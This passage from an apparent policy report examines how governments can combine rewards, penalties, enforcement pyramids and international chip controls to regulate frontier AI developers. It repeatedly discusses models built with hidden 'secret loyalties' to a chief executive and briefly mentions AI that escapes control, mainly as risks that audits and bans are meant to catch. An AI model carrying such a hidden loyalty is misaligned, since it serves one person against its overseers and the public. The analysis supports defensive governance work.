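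Government verification would be more convincing if the verifier were independent. The federal centre that tests AI belongs to the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration that presents the accord as a success has a reason to prefer good news about it.

### Design tests for an incentive

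Before offering any of these benefits, a government can ask whether small firms can get it, whether it depends on the recipient's conduct, when it expires and who can take it away.

Small firms may be unable to benefit from an incentive even when the rules do not exclude them. Any two organisations could use the Schiff–Banks exemption, but only companies with a frontier model could use it to delay a frontier release. Small developers may also be unable to afford the audit that qualifies them for a contract. A government can pay for their audits, or scale the standard to the size of the business, as Ohio does for cybersecurity. It can also require large companies to publish the standards they write and open them to comment before any agency adopts them. These steps make the incentives fairer and also protect the balance of power, because a benefit that only the largest companies can obtain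 widens their lead.

Incentives should be conditional on measures that directly limit abuse of power. A subsidy for "AI safety" could pay for better refusals of dangerous chemistry questions without restricting the chief executive's access to the company's models. Better conditions would require a company to pass an outside test for secret loyalties in its models, keep records of who uses its strongest internal model, or give outside researchers access to that model. The government should pay only after it has evidence that the company has met the conditions. If it pays a three-year subsidy in full at the start, the company has little to lose by breaking them later. Quarterly payments, each made after an inspection, keep some of the reward at stake until the last payment.

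A time limit forces the government to reconsider a benefit after the recipient has grown. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cyber threats, and Congress set it to expire after ten years. The Schiff–Banks bill borrows definitions from that law but not its expiry date. The drawback of an expiry date is that useful protection can lapse because of an unrelated dispute. ArcaMax reports that political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency have helped to hold up a long-term renewal of the 2015 law, and that a draft AI bill would extend it through fiscal 2035. A long period is reasonable for sharing technical warnings, which gives companies little extra power, but a few months would be safer for an agreement to withhold models, with a fresh application each time.

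An agency may have the legal right to cancel a contract but be unable to run its payroll or air defences without the supplier. It should therefore rehearse a switch to another system before signing, and refuse terms that would make the switch impossible. Cancellation should also be quick, since a company whose models improve every few months can gain a great deal during two years of litigation. Suspending payments while a court considers the case would reduce that gain.

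The power to revoke a benefit can also be abused. A president could threaten to cancel the contracts of any company that refused to give the armed forces a model loyal only to the president. The statute or contract should therefore state the grounds for withdrawal, and a court should be able to review them, so that a company can lose its benefit for building a secret loyalty into a model but not for refusing to do so.

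## Combining rewards and penalties in one regime

Withdrawing a benefit is already a mild penalty, so a government that offers rewards must also decide how they fit with its fines and prohibitions. Rewards cost the government more as compliance rises, while penalties cost it less. With ten developers, a reward scheme pays one developer if only one complies and nine if nine comply. A penalty scheme costs money for each company that does not comply, because officials have to investigate it and defend the penalty in court. The table assumes that each reward and each penalty costs the government 20.

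| Developers complying | Cost of rewarding them | Cost of penalizing the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 180 |
| 3 | 60 | 140 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 |
| 7 | 140 | 60 |
| 9 | 180 | 20 |

Rewards are cheaper than penalties until half the developers comply. If a case against a well-funded AI company cost 60, rewards would stay cheaper until seven of the ten developers complied.

### Rewarding first and punishing later

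In *First carrot, then stick*, Chen, Sasaki and colleagues (2015) worked out how an institution with a fixed budget should combine rewards and penalties. In their main example, people meet in groups of five and each decides whether to put 1 into a common pool. The pool is doubled and shared equally among all five, so a contributor gets back only 0.4 of the 1 they put in and would be 0.6 better off keeping it. The institution can spend δ per person. It divides the group's budget among contributors as rewards or among free riders as penalties, so a lone contributor gets the whole reward and a lone free rider the whole penalty. Over time, people copy whichever choice earns more.

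Suppose a share x of the population contributes, and each unit of spending changes someone's payoff by one unit. On average, the two tools make contributing more attractive by these amounts:

Rewards: δ(1 − (1 − x)⁵) / x

Penalties: δ(1 − x⁵) / (1 − x)

Rewards have a larger effect than penalties until half the population contributes, after which penalties have the larger effect. The best policy is therefore to spend everything on rewards up to that point and everything on penalties after it. A gradual shift from one to the other does worse.

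Switching from rewards to penalties cuts the required budget by about half. To move a population from all free riders to all contributors, the effect has to exceed 0.6 at every value of x. Rewards alone need a budget of 0.6 per person because they add only δ near the end, where they are weakest, and penalties alone need the same because they are weakest at the beginning. The switching policy is weakest at the halfway point, but it still adds 1.94δ there, so a budget of about 0.31 per person is enough. If penalties were 50% more effective than rewards per unit spent, the institution should switch earlier, at about 38%.

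Rewards are also a very expensive way to keep compliance high, because the institution has to keep paying everyone who was contributing anyway. When a single free rider appeared in a population of contributors, Chen and colleagues found that restoring full cooperation cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much with rewards as with penalties or the switching policy.

The institution in this model always knows who contributed and pays nothing to find out, unlike a regulator of AI companies. The model also describes large populations, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and one of them can do great damage even if all the others behave. Sequencing therefore suits duties that a regulator can observe and few companies now perform, such as letting outsiders test models for secret loyalties. A government could pay for the early audits and make them compulsory once half the frontier developers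 have had one. It should announce the end date at the start, or some companies will wait for a bigger subsidy. A short reward period also limits how much public money goes to firms that are already powerful.

The enforcement that costs the institution least is not always best for society. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) measures welfare as everyone's combined payoff minus the institution's spending. A reward that costs 1 and delivers 1 leaves this total unchanged, while a penalty that costs 1 to impose and takes 1 from its target lowers it by 2. Suppose a group has ten players, and each one who cooperates adds a net 2 to the group's payoff. If five cooperate, the total is 10 when the institution rewards them but 0 when it penalizes the other five. If nine cooperate, the totals are 18 and 16. This is another reason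 to save penalties for when few companies need them.

A fine is less wasteful than the model implies, because the treasury receives the money. The calculation applies better to sanctions that destroy value, such as taking a useful AI model off the market. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the incentive that maximizes welfare is either zero or close to a target they can calculate, and that it can differ from the incentive that secures cooperation at the lowest cost.

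### A model of developers racing for a prize

The common-pool game leaves out competition between developers. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between two AI developers. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions, which costs money and gives a speed of 1, or ignores them, which costs nothing and gives a higher speed, s. The developers share a small income each round according to their speed, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. An unsafe winner has a probability p_r of suffering a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

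In the standard example, a safe developer needs 100 rounds to win a prize of 10,000, so the prize is worth 100 per round. With s = 1.5, an unsafe developer finishes in two-thirds of the time, so the prize is worth 150 per round. The table shows each developer's average payoff per round, excluding the small income and the cost of precautions.

| Probability of disaster, p_r | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
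|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 60 | 120 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | 0 |

At 0.6, both developers would be better off if both were safe, since each would get 50 instead of 30. But each does better by being unsafe, whatever the other does. This is the only row where a regulator has a problem to solve. At 0.9, disaster is so likely that safe behaviour usually spreads without intervention. At 0.2, the developers do better when both take the risk.

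Under the same payoffs, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if 1 > (1 − p_r)s, which means p_r > 1 − 1/s. Safe behaviour tends to spread if it pays more on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires p_r > 1 − 1/(3s). For s = 1.5, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78, so private and social interest conflict when the probability of disaster is between those values.

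The conflict also depends on how long the race lasts. Han and colleagues find that when it takes so many rounds that ordinary income matters more than the prize, safe strategies usually prevail without regulation, and in some conditions a regulator should even encourage risk. A policy designer would need to know the odds of disaster and the length of the race, but nobody knows either for advanced AI.

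### What sanctions and rewards do to the race

A sequel, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), lets safe developers respond to their rivals. A punisher slows down a rival that was unsafe in the previous round, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it. A rewarder speeds up a rival that was safe, perhaps by sharing knowledge or staff. Either response also slows the developer that makes it.

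Sanctions help even when they are inefficient. If punishing slows both developers by 1.0, the formulas for s = 1.5 imply that safe developers that punish have the advantage over unsafe ones once p_r exceeds about 0.60, compared with 0.78 if they never punish. If punishing stops both developers completely, punishers have the advantage throughout the zone of conflict. But sanctions that greatly slow the target and barely slow the punisher also suppress unsafe development when p_r is below 0.33, where taking the risk is better for everyone. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

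Rewards avoid that problem, but they work only if they speed up the recipient by more than they slow the giver. With a gain of 3.0 for the recipient and a loss of 1.5 for the giver, rewarders have the advantage over unsafe developers when p_r exceeds about 0.44. Rewarders remain rare because safe developers that accept rewards without giving any do better, but rewarders still help safe behaviour spread before they disappear. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when the level of risk is unknown, and that sanctions are stronger when the risk is known to be high.

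The 2020 paper tests rewards and sanctions together only in its supplement, where it adds punishers and rewarders to the same population. Unsafe behaviour is about as common as with sanctions alone. Punishers accept rewards but never give any, so they displace the rewarders. This result doesn't support combining the two tools, but it isn't evidence against a regulator that uses both either, because a government does not have to compete with the firms it rewards.

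### Punishing only those who break a pledge

Over-regulation is hard to avoid if nobody can measure the risk in advance. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes letting developers choose whether to promise to be safe. If both rivals promise, a developer that breaks its promise faces a sanction. A developer that refuses to promise can take risks without punishment.

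When a developer refuses to promise safety, rivals that were willing to promise also stop being safe. In simulations, developers that openly take risks dominate when disaster is unlikely, those that promise safety and punish rivals for breaking the same promise dominate in the lower part of the conflict zone, and unconditionally safe developers dominate when disaster is very likely. The results are similar whether a rival or an outside institution imposes the sanction. When sanctions are weak, some developers promise safety and then ignore it.

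California's SB 53 has a similar structure in that it fines a large developer for breaching its own published framework, although the law requires the developer to publish one. The White House accord has promises but no sanctions, and in the model this arrangement attracts cheats.

Publicity can replace some formal sanctions. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) model users who follow media reports about which AI products are safe. If every user relies on a source that is right with probability q, a safe developer sells to a share q of users and an unsafe developer sells to a share 1 − q. Safety is then more profitable only if it costs less than (2q − 1) times the value of selling to everyone. When reports are right 90% of the time, that limit is 80% of the value. At 60% accuracy it drops to 20%, and at 50% publicity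 has no effect. A secret loyalty is designed to be invisible to reporters, so q would be close to 0.5.

### From carelessness to deliberate abuse

These race models all concern companies that cut corners, but part of their logic also applies to people who want power. In both cases, being first is worth a great deal, and a sanction works better when rivals or regulators can observe the forbidden conduct. The advice on pledges is useful for companies that intend to behave but fear that others will not.

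The biggest difference is who is harmed. In the basic race, disaster strikes the careless developer and destroys its winnings, so a high p_r restrains it. A chief executive who plants a secret loyalty faces no comparable disaster, because if the scheme works, other people suffer. For that executive p_r is close to zero, and with s = 1.5 the table would show 150 for cheating against a safe rival and 50 for restraint. Han and colleagues report that their results hold when the developers in the race share the damage, but that does not cover harm to citizens outside the race.

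Punishing all fast and risky development would be over-regulation, because such development can benefit society. That objection does not apply to punishing secret obedience, since a model that secretly obeys one person is not beneficial at any level of risk. The argument for letting companies opt out of a pledge also fails here, because the people most likely to abuse their power would decline to make it.

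Finally, sanctions in the race model arrive one round after the offence. That is soon enough when there are 100 rounds, but a coup may have only one, and the winner may control the police afterwards. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews this line of work and lists the effect of firms, users and regulators on power concentration as an open question. It also notes that existing models focus on winner-takes-all races and neglect the social setting. Legislators can take the warning about broad penalties from these models, but should not use their numbers to set penalties for abuse of power.

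### What people do in experiments

Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund tested rewards and punishments, separately and together, in *The Carrot or the Stick* (2002; journal version 2003). One participant, the proposer, suggested how to split $2.40 with another, the responder. Depending on which of four versions of the game they played, the responder could pay to increase the proposer's earnings, pay to reduce them, do either, or do neither. No pair met more than once, so responders could not reward or punish in the hope of better treatment from the same person later.

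*The Carrot or the Stick* found that rewards alone had little effect on how cooperative proposers were, punishments alone had some, and having both had a "dramatic" effect. It describes the two as complements. People's willingness to pay for rewards also depended on whether they could punish. A plausible explanation for the combined effect is that the threat of punishment rules out the meanest offers, while the hope of a reward makes it worthwhile to offer more than the minimum. A regulator could combine them in the same way, with a penalty for failing to meet a basic duty and a reward for doing more.

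This is the best direct evidence for combining rewards and penalties, but the stakes were a couple of dollars and the participants had no power to protect. The largest review of the field, *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011), pooled 187 results from 76 papers but cannot confirm the finding because it left out every condition that used both tools at once.

| | Punishment | Reward |
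|---|---|---|
| Number of results | 154 | 33 |
| Average effect, in standard deviations | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.31 to 0.70 |
| Spread of true effects between studies | 0.53 | 0.45 |

The difference between the averages is not statistically significant. An effect of 0.70 means that, if contributions follow a bell curve, a random person who faces punishment will contribute more than a random person who does not about 69% of the time. The figure for rewards is 64%. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* (2025) also concludes that both tools increase cooperation but that it is unclear which works better. Groups may still end up richer with rewards. *Carrots trump sticks for fostering cooperation* (Yong, 2009) describes an experiment by David Rand in which both tools increased cooperation, but groups that could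 reward each other earned far more money.

The effects varied widely around these averages. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the figures imply that punishment would reduce cooperation in about one setting in eleven, and rewards in about one in eight. Punishment had a very large effect in an Australian sample (2.14) and almost none in samples from Greece, Saudi Arabia and Oman, although all played the same game. Incentives worked better when they were costly to give, which Balliet and colleagues had predicted because people who pay to punish seem to care about the group. Punishment also worked better when the same people kept meeting, as a regulator and a handful of AI companies do. It made no clear difference whether the incentives came from fellow players or a central authority.

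A penalty can encourage the behaviour it is meant to stop. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Israel for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres began to charge parents 10 shekels for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. Late pick-ups roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine in week 17. Parents had felt some obligation to the staff, and the fine seems to have turned lateness into a service they could buy.

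The compliance condition leaves out that sense of obligation. Suppose guilt deters a person as much as an expected fine of 30 would. If a fine with an expected cost of 10 removes the guilt, it makes the offence more attractive by 20. Two studies by Tenbrunsel and Messick in the meta-analysis also found that people cooperated less when there were sanctions, with effects of −0.43 and −0.67. Balliet and colleagues note that such side effects may not matter when an incentive is strong and inescapable, but that it is often impossible to create such an incentive.

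Chief executives differ from day-care parents, and a company's lawyers may feel no guilt that a fine could remove, but its engineers might. If a law sets a modest fine for tampering with a model's loyalties, managers could present the tampering to staff as a cost the company has decided to bear. A criminal prohibition makes that harder because it marks the act as wrong regardless of what the company is willing to pay.

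### The enforcement pyramid

The experiments suggest using both tools and being careful with small fines, but they don't show how an official should respond when a company breaks a rule. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, gives the best-known answer. It starts from the observation that some companies obey because they think they should and others only when it is profitable. An inspector who punishes everyone antagonizes the companies that were willing to comply, but if inspectors only use persuasion, the rest can break the rules without penalty.

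Their solution is an enforcement pyramid, which an official climbs one level at a time:

1. The official explains the rule and tries to persuade the company to follow it.
2. If that fails, the official sends a formal warning.
3. The next response is a civil penalty, such as a fine.
4. Criminal prosecution follows if the fine has no effect.
5. The official suspends the company's licence to operate.
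6. As a last resort, the official revokes the licence.

The official moves back down the pyramid when the company starts to cooperate. The pyramid's shape represents how often each response should occur, with persuasion used often at the bottom and license revocation very rarely at the top. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that persuasion works because the penalties at the top are severe. A company that knows the regulator can close it down has good reason to listen to friendly advice.

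The pyramid can save a lot of money. Suppose ten companies break a rule. Trying persuasion on all ten costs 1 each and is enough for seven of them. Warning the remaining three costs 5 each and is enough for two more. Taking the last company to court costs 100. The total is 10 + 15 + 100 = 125, compared with 1,000 for taking all ten to court.

Braithwaite's later work adds a matching pyramid of supports, in which companies that exceed their duties earn praise, then prizes or grants. This fits well with the findings of Chen and colleagues, because their switch from rewards to penalties applies to the whole industry, while the pyramid guides the regulator's next step with one company. A regulator can therefore pay early adopters and still start with a friendly phone call when one of them falls short.

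### Which tools belong together

In *Smart Regulation* (1998), Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky criticize the pyramid for relying on the government alone. They propose a pyramid with three faces: the state, the industry's own self-regulation, and outside parties such as insurers, lenders and campaign groups. If one is weak, another can increase the pressure. A government that depends on an AI company for its payroll system may be unable to threaten the company, but the company's insurer could raise premiums or refuse cover.

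Some combinations of policy tools work better than others. Information requirements help almost any other tool, because both fines and rewards depend on knowing what a company did. Subsidies usually go well with binding rules, since they lower the cost of complying. A detailed technical requirement goes badly with a tax on the same harm, because the tax is meant to let companies find their own cheapest solution, while the requirement makes them use a particular one. In AI, a law that prescribed a single test for secret loyalties would make a prize for inventing better ones less effective.

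Using every available tool is a mistake, because each one adds costs and some cancel each other out. For AI companies, an important example is a reward for self-reporting that is outweighed by the fine. Suppose a developer discovers that someone used its strongest model without the required log. If it stays silent, it faces a 0.2 chance of a fine of 50, or an average loss of 10. If the regulator pays 5 for a report but still imposes the full fine, reporting costs the developer 45, so it will stay silent. The developer is better off reporting only if the fine for a self-reported breach is less than 15. This reduced fine should cover mistakes and the acts of junior staff, but not any executive who ordered the breach.

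Having a penalty available can also make people less generous. Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson ran an experiment in which one participant sent another a wage, hoping for cooperation in return. When senders could also punish, they offered lower wages, and cooperation fell because recipients had been cooperating to repay trust. Many senders also chose punishments too weak to compel high cooperation. Punishment worked best when it was strong and the sender had committed to it in advance. A regulator that gains new powers to fine should therefore not assume that it can cut the money for audits.

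### Objections to gradual escalation

The pyramid depends on the regulator and the company dealing with each other repeatedly. If the regulator always responds to a first offence with advice, that offence goes unpunished. This is tolerable when the company gains little from the offence, but a company that can gain everything from one act has no reason to fear the harsher penalties higher up the pyramid.

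Escalation can also stall. In *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), Robert Baldwin and Julia Black point out that companies sometimes break rules for reasons other than weak pressure, so more pressure may not help. They add that regulators may lack the resources or political support to escalate, and that returning to friendly persuasion after a prosecution is hard. The European Commission's unit for evaluating models is small and could probably manage only a few serious disputes at once.

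Discretion also creates a risk that officials who spend years persuading a company will come to share its view of its problems, which is how regulatory capture often begins. Ayres and Braithwaite anticipated this and proposed giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator and the power to bring cases it ignores. For AI, security concerns would make full access difficult, but several independent auditors could do part of these groups' job.

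Smart regulation offers many tools but little guidance on which mix to choose before the results are in. With many enforcers, each may also assume that another is watching, but an insurer, for example, has no reason to look for a secret loyalty that would never lead to a claim.

### One developer on the pyramid

These objections are manageable when the breach is minor and the regulator can see it. For example, a frontier developer with annual revenue of €10 billion might have to record everyone who uses its strongest internal model and let outside auditors read the records. In return, the government would pay part of the audit costs every quarter.

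| What the developer does | How the regulator responds |
|---|---|
| Loses some records through a software fault | Explains the rule, helps to fix the fault and sets a deadline |
| Misses the deadline | Issues a public warning and stops the quarterly payment |
| Keeps the auditors out | Imposes a fine, up to €300 million if the limit is 3% of revenue |
| Pays the fine and still refuses | Suspends government contracts and blocks new models from the market |
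| Destroys records | Refers the case to prosecutors and asks a court to remove the executives responsible |

Stopping the payment is useful because it is quick. An appeal might delay a €300 million fine for years, whereas the regulator can withhold the next instalment within weeks if the agreement allows it. After a year of clean audits, the payments resume, and the regulator again starts with its mildest response if the company makes another mistake. Ayres and Braithwaite also reserve the top of their pyramid for removing a company's ability to operate, for use against companies that no sanction would persuade to comply.

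Suppose the auditors find that the developer's new model secretly obeys the company's chief executive and that the army is about to install it. Starting with persuasion would be a mistake, because it would warn the executive and leave time to finish the scheme. If each level of escalation takes three months and the scheme has a 20% chance of becoming irreversible during each one, the chance that it becomes irreversible before the regulator reaches the fifth level is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. Once it is irreversible, the expected penalty is close to zero, because nobody is left to impose it. *Smart Regulation* makes the same exception for irreversible or catastrophic harm, on the grounds that the damage may be done before the regulator knows how far to escalate.

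The law should prohibit acts of this kind from the start and make even a first offence punishable without prior warning. It should list them narrowly: building a secret loyalty into a model, supplying such a model to the armed forces, and disabling the records that would reveal the loyalty. The regulator can still begin with a reversible step, ordering the developer to stop deploying the model and preserve the evidence, and leave punishment to a court. If the order turns out to be wrong, the developer will have lost a few weeks of sales.

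How much evidence the order requires depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If q is the probability that the loyalty is real, stopping the company is worthwhile when q is greater than S/(S + H), where S is the harm from stopping an innocent company and H is the harm from failing to stop a guilty one. If H is 100 times S, a probability of about 1% is enough. An official who wanted to cripple a company for political reasons could exploit a threshold that low, so the order should lapse within days unless a judge renews it on stronger evidence.

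A regime that bans secret loyalties in AI models can still include rewards, but it should pay developers only for opening their models to outside testing. If it paid a developer merely for not building a secret loyalty, other developers would have a reason to hint that they might build one.

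## Bringing in other states with shared benefits and trade limits

A government can ban secret loyalties and pay developers to open their models to testing, but a developer that dislikes these rules may be able to train its next model abroad. In the earlier example, a penalty of 500 made abuse worth nothing, compared with 10 for complying. In a country that never prosecutes, there is no penalty to expect, so abuse is worth 100 minus the cost of moving. The developer would leave if moving cost less than 90. Raising the penalty at home would make no difference unless the home government could still penalize the developer abroad.

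The host country may just want the data centres and tax revenue, without approving of abuse. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls such a country a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven, and expects stricter states to refuse to sell it advanced chips. That refusal makes moving there less attractive, since a developer without new chips soon falls behind. But a state that gains nothing from the arrangement will look for other suppliers, so proposals for an international regime usually offer members benefits too.

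### Chips for Peace, commitment by commitment

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies form a coalition and admit most states willing to accept its terms. O'Keefe models the idea on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which helped lead to international rules on nuclear energy. Members would make three commitments.

They would first require any frontier model that a company developed or deployed on their territory to meet common standards. These standards would be aimed narrowly at preventing global catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics or AI that escapes control. A model without dangerous capabilities would fall outside the agreement. Governments would monitor the largest users of cloud computing to find out who was training frontier models.

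The catastrophes O'Keefe describes do not include abuse of power. A chief executive could plant a secret loyalty in a model that passed every test for biological and cyber risks, and the member state would still have kept its promise. So the coalition would have to add a test for secret loyalties to its standards. Governments would probably agree to this more readily than to a general definition of abuse of power, because few would openly defend a model that secretly obeys a chief executive.

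Under the second commitment, to share the benefits, states that gain most from AI would pay for programmes that help the others, especially poorer members. O'Keefe's list includes subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. These benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation. O'Keefe wants recipients to lead in choosing the benefits, and notes that China may offer technological help with fewer conditions.

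Access to a model on the provider's own servers is safer to give than chips or a copy of the model, because the provider can cut off access at any time, while a state that left the coalition could keep the chips or the copy. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States might use such benefits, suggests further precautions, such as offering models one to three generations old or models that do only one job. But a revocable benefit makes the recipient dependent on the giver, so a country whose hospitals ran on an American model would hesitate to criticise an American president.

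The recipient may also doubt that the benefit will arrive. *Sharing the AI Windfall* warns that a state far ahead in AI could eventually break nearly all of its promises with few consequences. A state that sees an even chance of receiving a benefit worth 40 will value it at only 20. The essay's remedies include small, reversible steps by both sides and valuable assets in escrow, which a state forfeits if it breaks the agreement. These have to be in place before the leading state's advantage becomes overwhelming.

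The third commitment is to stop outsiders from undercutting the first two. Members would restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and might extend the limits to large-scale cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models (the numbers that encode what a model has learned). They would also require developers to protect those weights from theft. O'Keefe compares the early coalition to COCOM, the committee that coordinated Western export controls during the Cold War.

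An international body would write the standards and send inspectors. Members would put the standards into national law and review one another. A state that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier chips and models. O'Keefe concedes that the scheme probably works best when private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. This is a serious limitation for preventing abuse of power, because a head of state who wants an army of loyal machines will not inspect it honestly.

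### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes two institutions. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor developers and data centres, and promote access to AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that did not comply with the agency's standards. The nuclear regime has the same structure. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports to states outside IAEA safeguards.

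| | Chips for Peace | International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | Access to models, computing capacity, training, cash | Permission to import advanced chips |
| Main restriction | Outsiders lose chips and possibly cloud computing and model weights | Non-compliant states cannot import advanced chips in bulk |
| Who checks | An international body, fellow members and national intelligence services | The agency, through remote monitoring and later through visits |
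| China | Membership left open | Probably outside the agency at first, but able to regain chips by proving compliance |

Belfield's main reward is access to chips, and the main restriction is a limit on that access. This suits states such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which can afford huge data centres and so could become havens. It offers little to a poor country that would never order thousands of advanced chips. O'Keefe's wider list of benefits would matter more to such a country.

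The restriction could be narrow. Belfield and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips would count as state-of-the-art AI chips. These chips go out of date too quickly for a state to stockpile them usefully. A registry of their owners could begin with reports from just six companies. An inspector could check a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply, which takes longer if someone has moved the chip far away.

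All of this assumes that the best models need enormous computing power. Belfield says that the proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly, and algorithms have since done so. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, as estimated earlier, a haven could reproduce the frontier models of two years ago with a thirty-sixth of the computing power originally needed. Those models could be enough for the haven to control its own population. Chip limits can therefore protect a lead but cannot keep a particular capability out of reach for long.

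### Two treaties that paired benefits with trade limits

The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs once common in refrigerators and aerosols. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

| | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations | 191 states have joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
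| Benefit | A fund that helps poorer members replace the chemicals, and extra time to do so | Access to civilian nuclear technology |
| Trade limit | No trade in the chemicals with non-parties | No nuclear exports to states without the required safeguards |
| Known failures | Illegal CFC production in eastern China after 2012 | Secret weapons programmes in member states, including Iraq and North Korea |

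China and India joined the Montreal Protocol only after its members agreed in 1990 to create the fund. The trade limits added pressure, because each new member left outsiders with fewer customers and suppliers.

An illustrative calculation shows how the two tools work together. Suppose joining costs a state 40 and brings benefits worth 10. An outsider loses trade worth 60 if members control the whole market, and proportionately less if they control a share n. The state joins if

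10 + 60n ≥ 40

which requires n to be at least 0.5. If the benefits rise to 25, a share of 0.25 is enough. Benefits therefore do most of the recruiting while the coalition is small, and trade limits do more as it grows. The earlier model of rewards and penalties had a similar pattern, with the institution switching to penalties once half the population cooperated.

A chip coalition could start well past that threshold. O'Keefe estimated that the United States and its allies account for more than 90% of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. At n = 0.9, an outsider would lose 54, so it would be better off joining even without benefits. Recruitment would then be quick, but the founders would have little reason to offer generous benefits.

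The Montreal Protocol also shows how to treat a member that fails to comply. Russia missed the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The other parties restricted its exports and helped pay to close its plants, and production ended in 2000. A later failure was harder to detect. Reported production of one chemical, CFC-11, had been close to zero since 2010, but in 2018 scientists found from air samples that emissions had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, although China had accepted money from the fund to close its CFC plants. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

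AI shares only some of the conditions that made this possible. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and even fewer make advanced AI chips. But manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals and keep selling refrigerators, whereas a state that gives up a frontier model has no equivalent substitute. Scientists could also detect CFC-11 from a distance without the producers' permission. Outsiders can identify a large data centre by its size and power consumption, but they can't tell whether the model inside has a secret loyalty.

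The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a closer match because its members still want the technology and because it also relies on controlling a scarce input. According to Belfield, each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. O'Keefe cautions that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so restricting them has greater downsides. The analogy also weakens over time, since better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given AI capability each year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall in this way.

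Governments can divert civilian aid to other uses. India, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor in its 1974 nuclear test, although it had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. An AI coalition would face the same problem if it gave members chips for hospitals and a government used them for surveillance.

Inspection took a long time to become effective. Belfield notes that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that the agency agreed its model for wider inspections more than a decade after its founding in 1957. Iraq still hid a weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, which led the agency to seek access to undeclared sites. North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Neither benefits nor trade limits persuaded it to stop, so other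 states were left to consider coercion.

The strongest members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have kept their commitments least reliably. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith, but all five still have nuclear weapons. In 2008 the United States persuaded other suppliers to exempt India from a ban on civilian nuclear trade, even though India remained outside the treaty. A chip coalition should expect similar exceptions for large countries that its leading member wants as allies.

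### American chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and in 2023 it extended licensing requirements to parts of the Middle East and Central Asia. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) describes three competing aims for this policy. Some officials and analysts want to keep the technology among close allies. Others, including many companies, want to sell it widely before Chinese rivals can. A third group wants to trade access for concessions.

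The Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule in January 2025 to serve all three aims. The rule put countries into three groups (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025, *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*). The limits below are in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

| Group | Access to advanced chips | How a country could get more |
|---|---|---|
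| Close allies | Almost unrestricted | Not needed |
| Most other countries | About 50,000 per country from 2025 to 2027, with some exceptions | An agreement with the United States, which could double the cap |
| Arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia | None | No route |

The rule limited the middle group's access to chips and offered more access as a reward. A government could get another 50,000 chips by signing an agreement, and a cloud company could exceed the ordinary limits by meeting strict security and reporting requirements. But the rule specified no way for a country to move up to the top group, which excluded partners such as India, Israel and Poland, several of which complained. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recommended keeping the groups, admitting more countries to the top one and telling the rest that they could earn promotion.

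The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. In Cooter's terms, this turned a sanction into a price. Paying for access does not commit a customer to any limits on how it uses the chips, so collecting revenue is a poor substitute for inspection.

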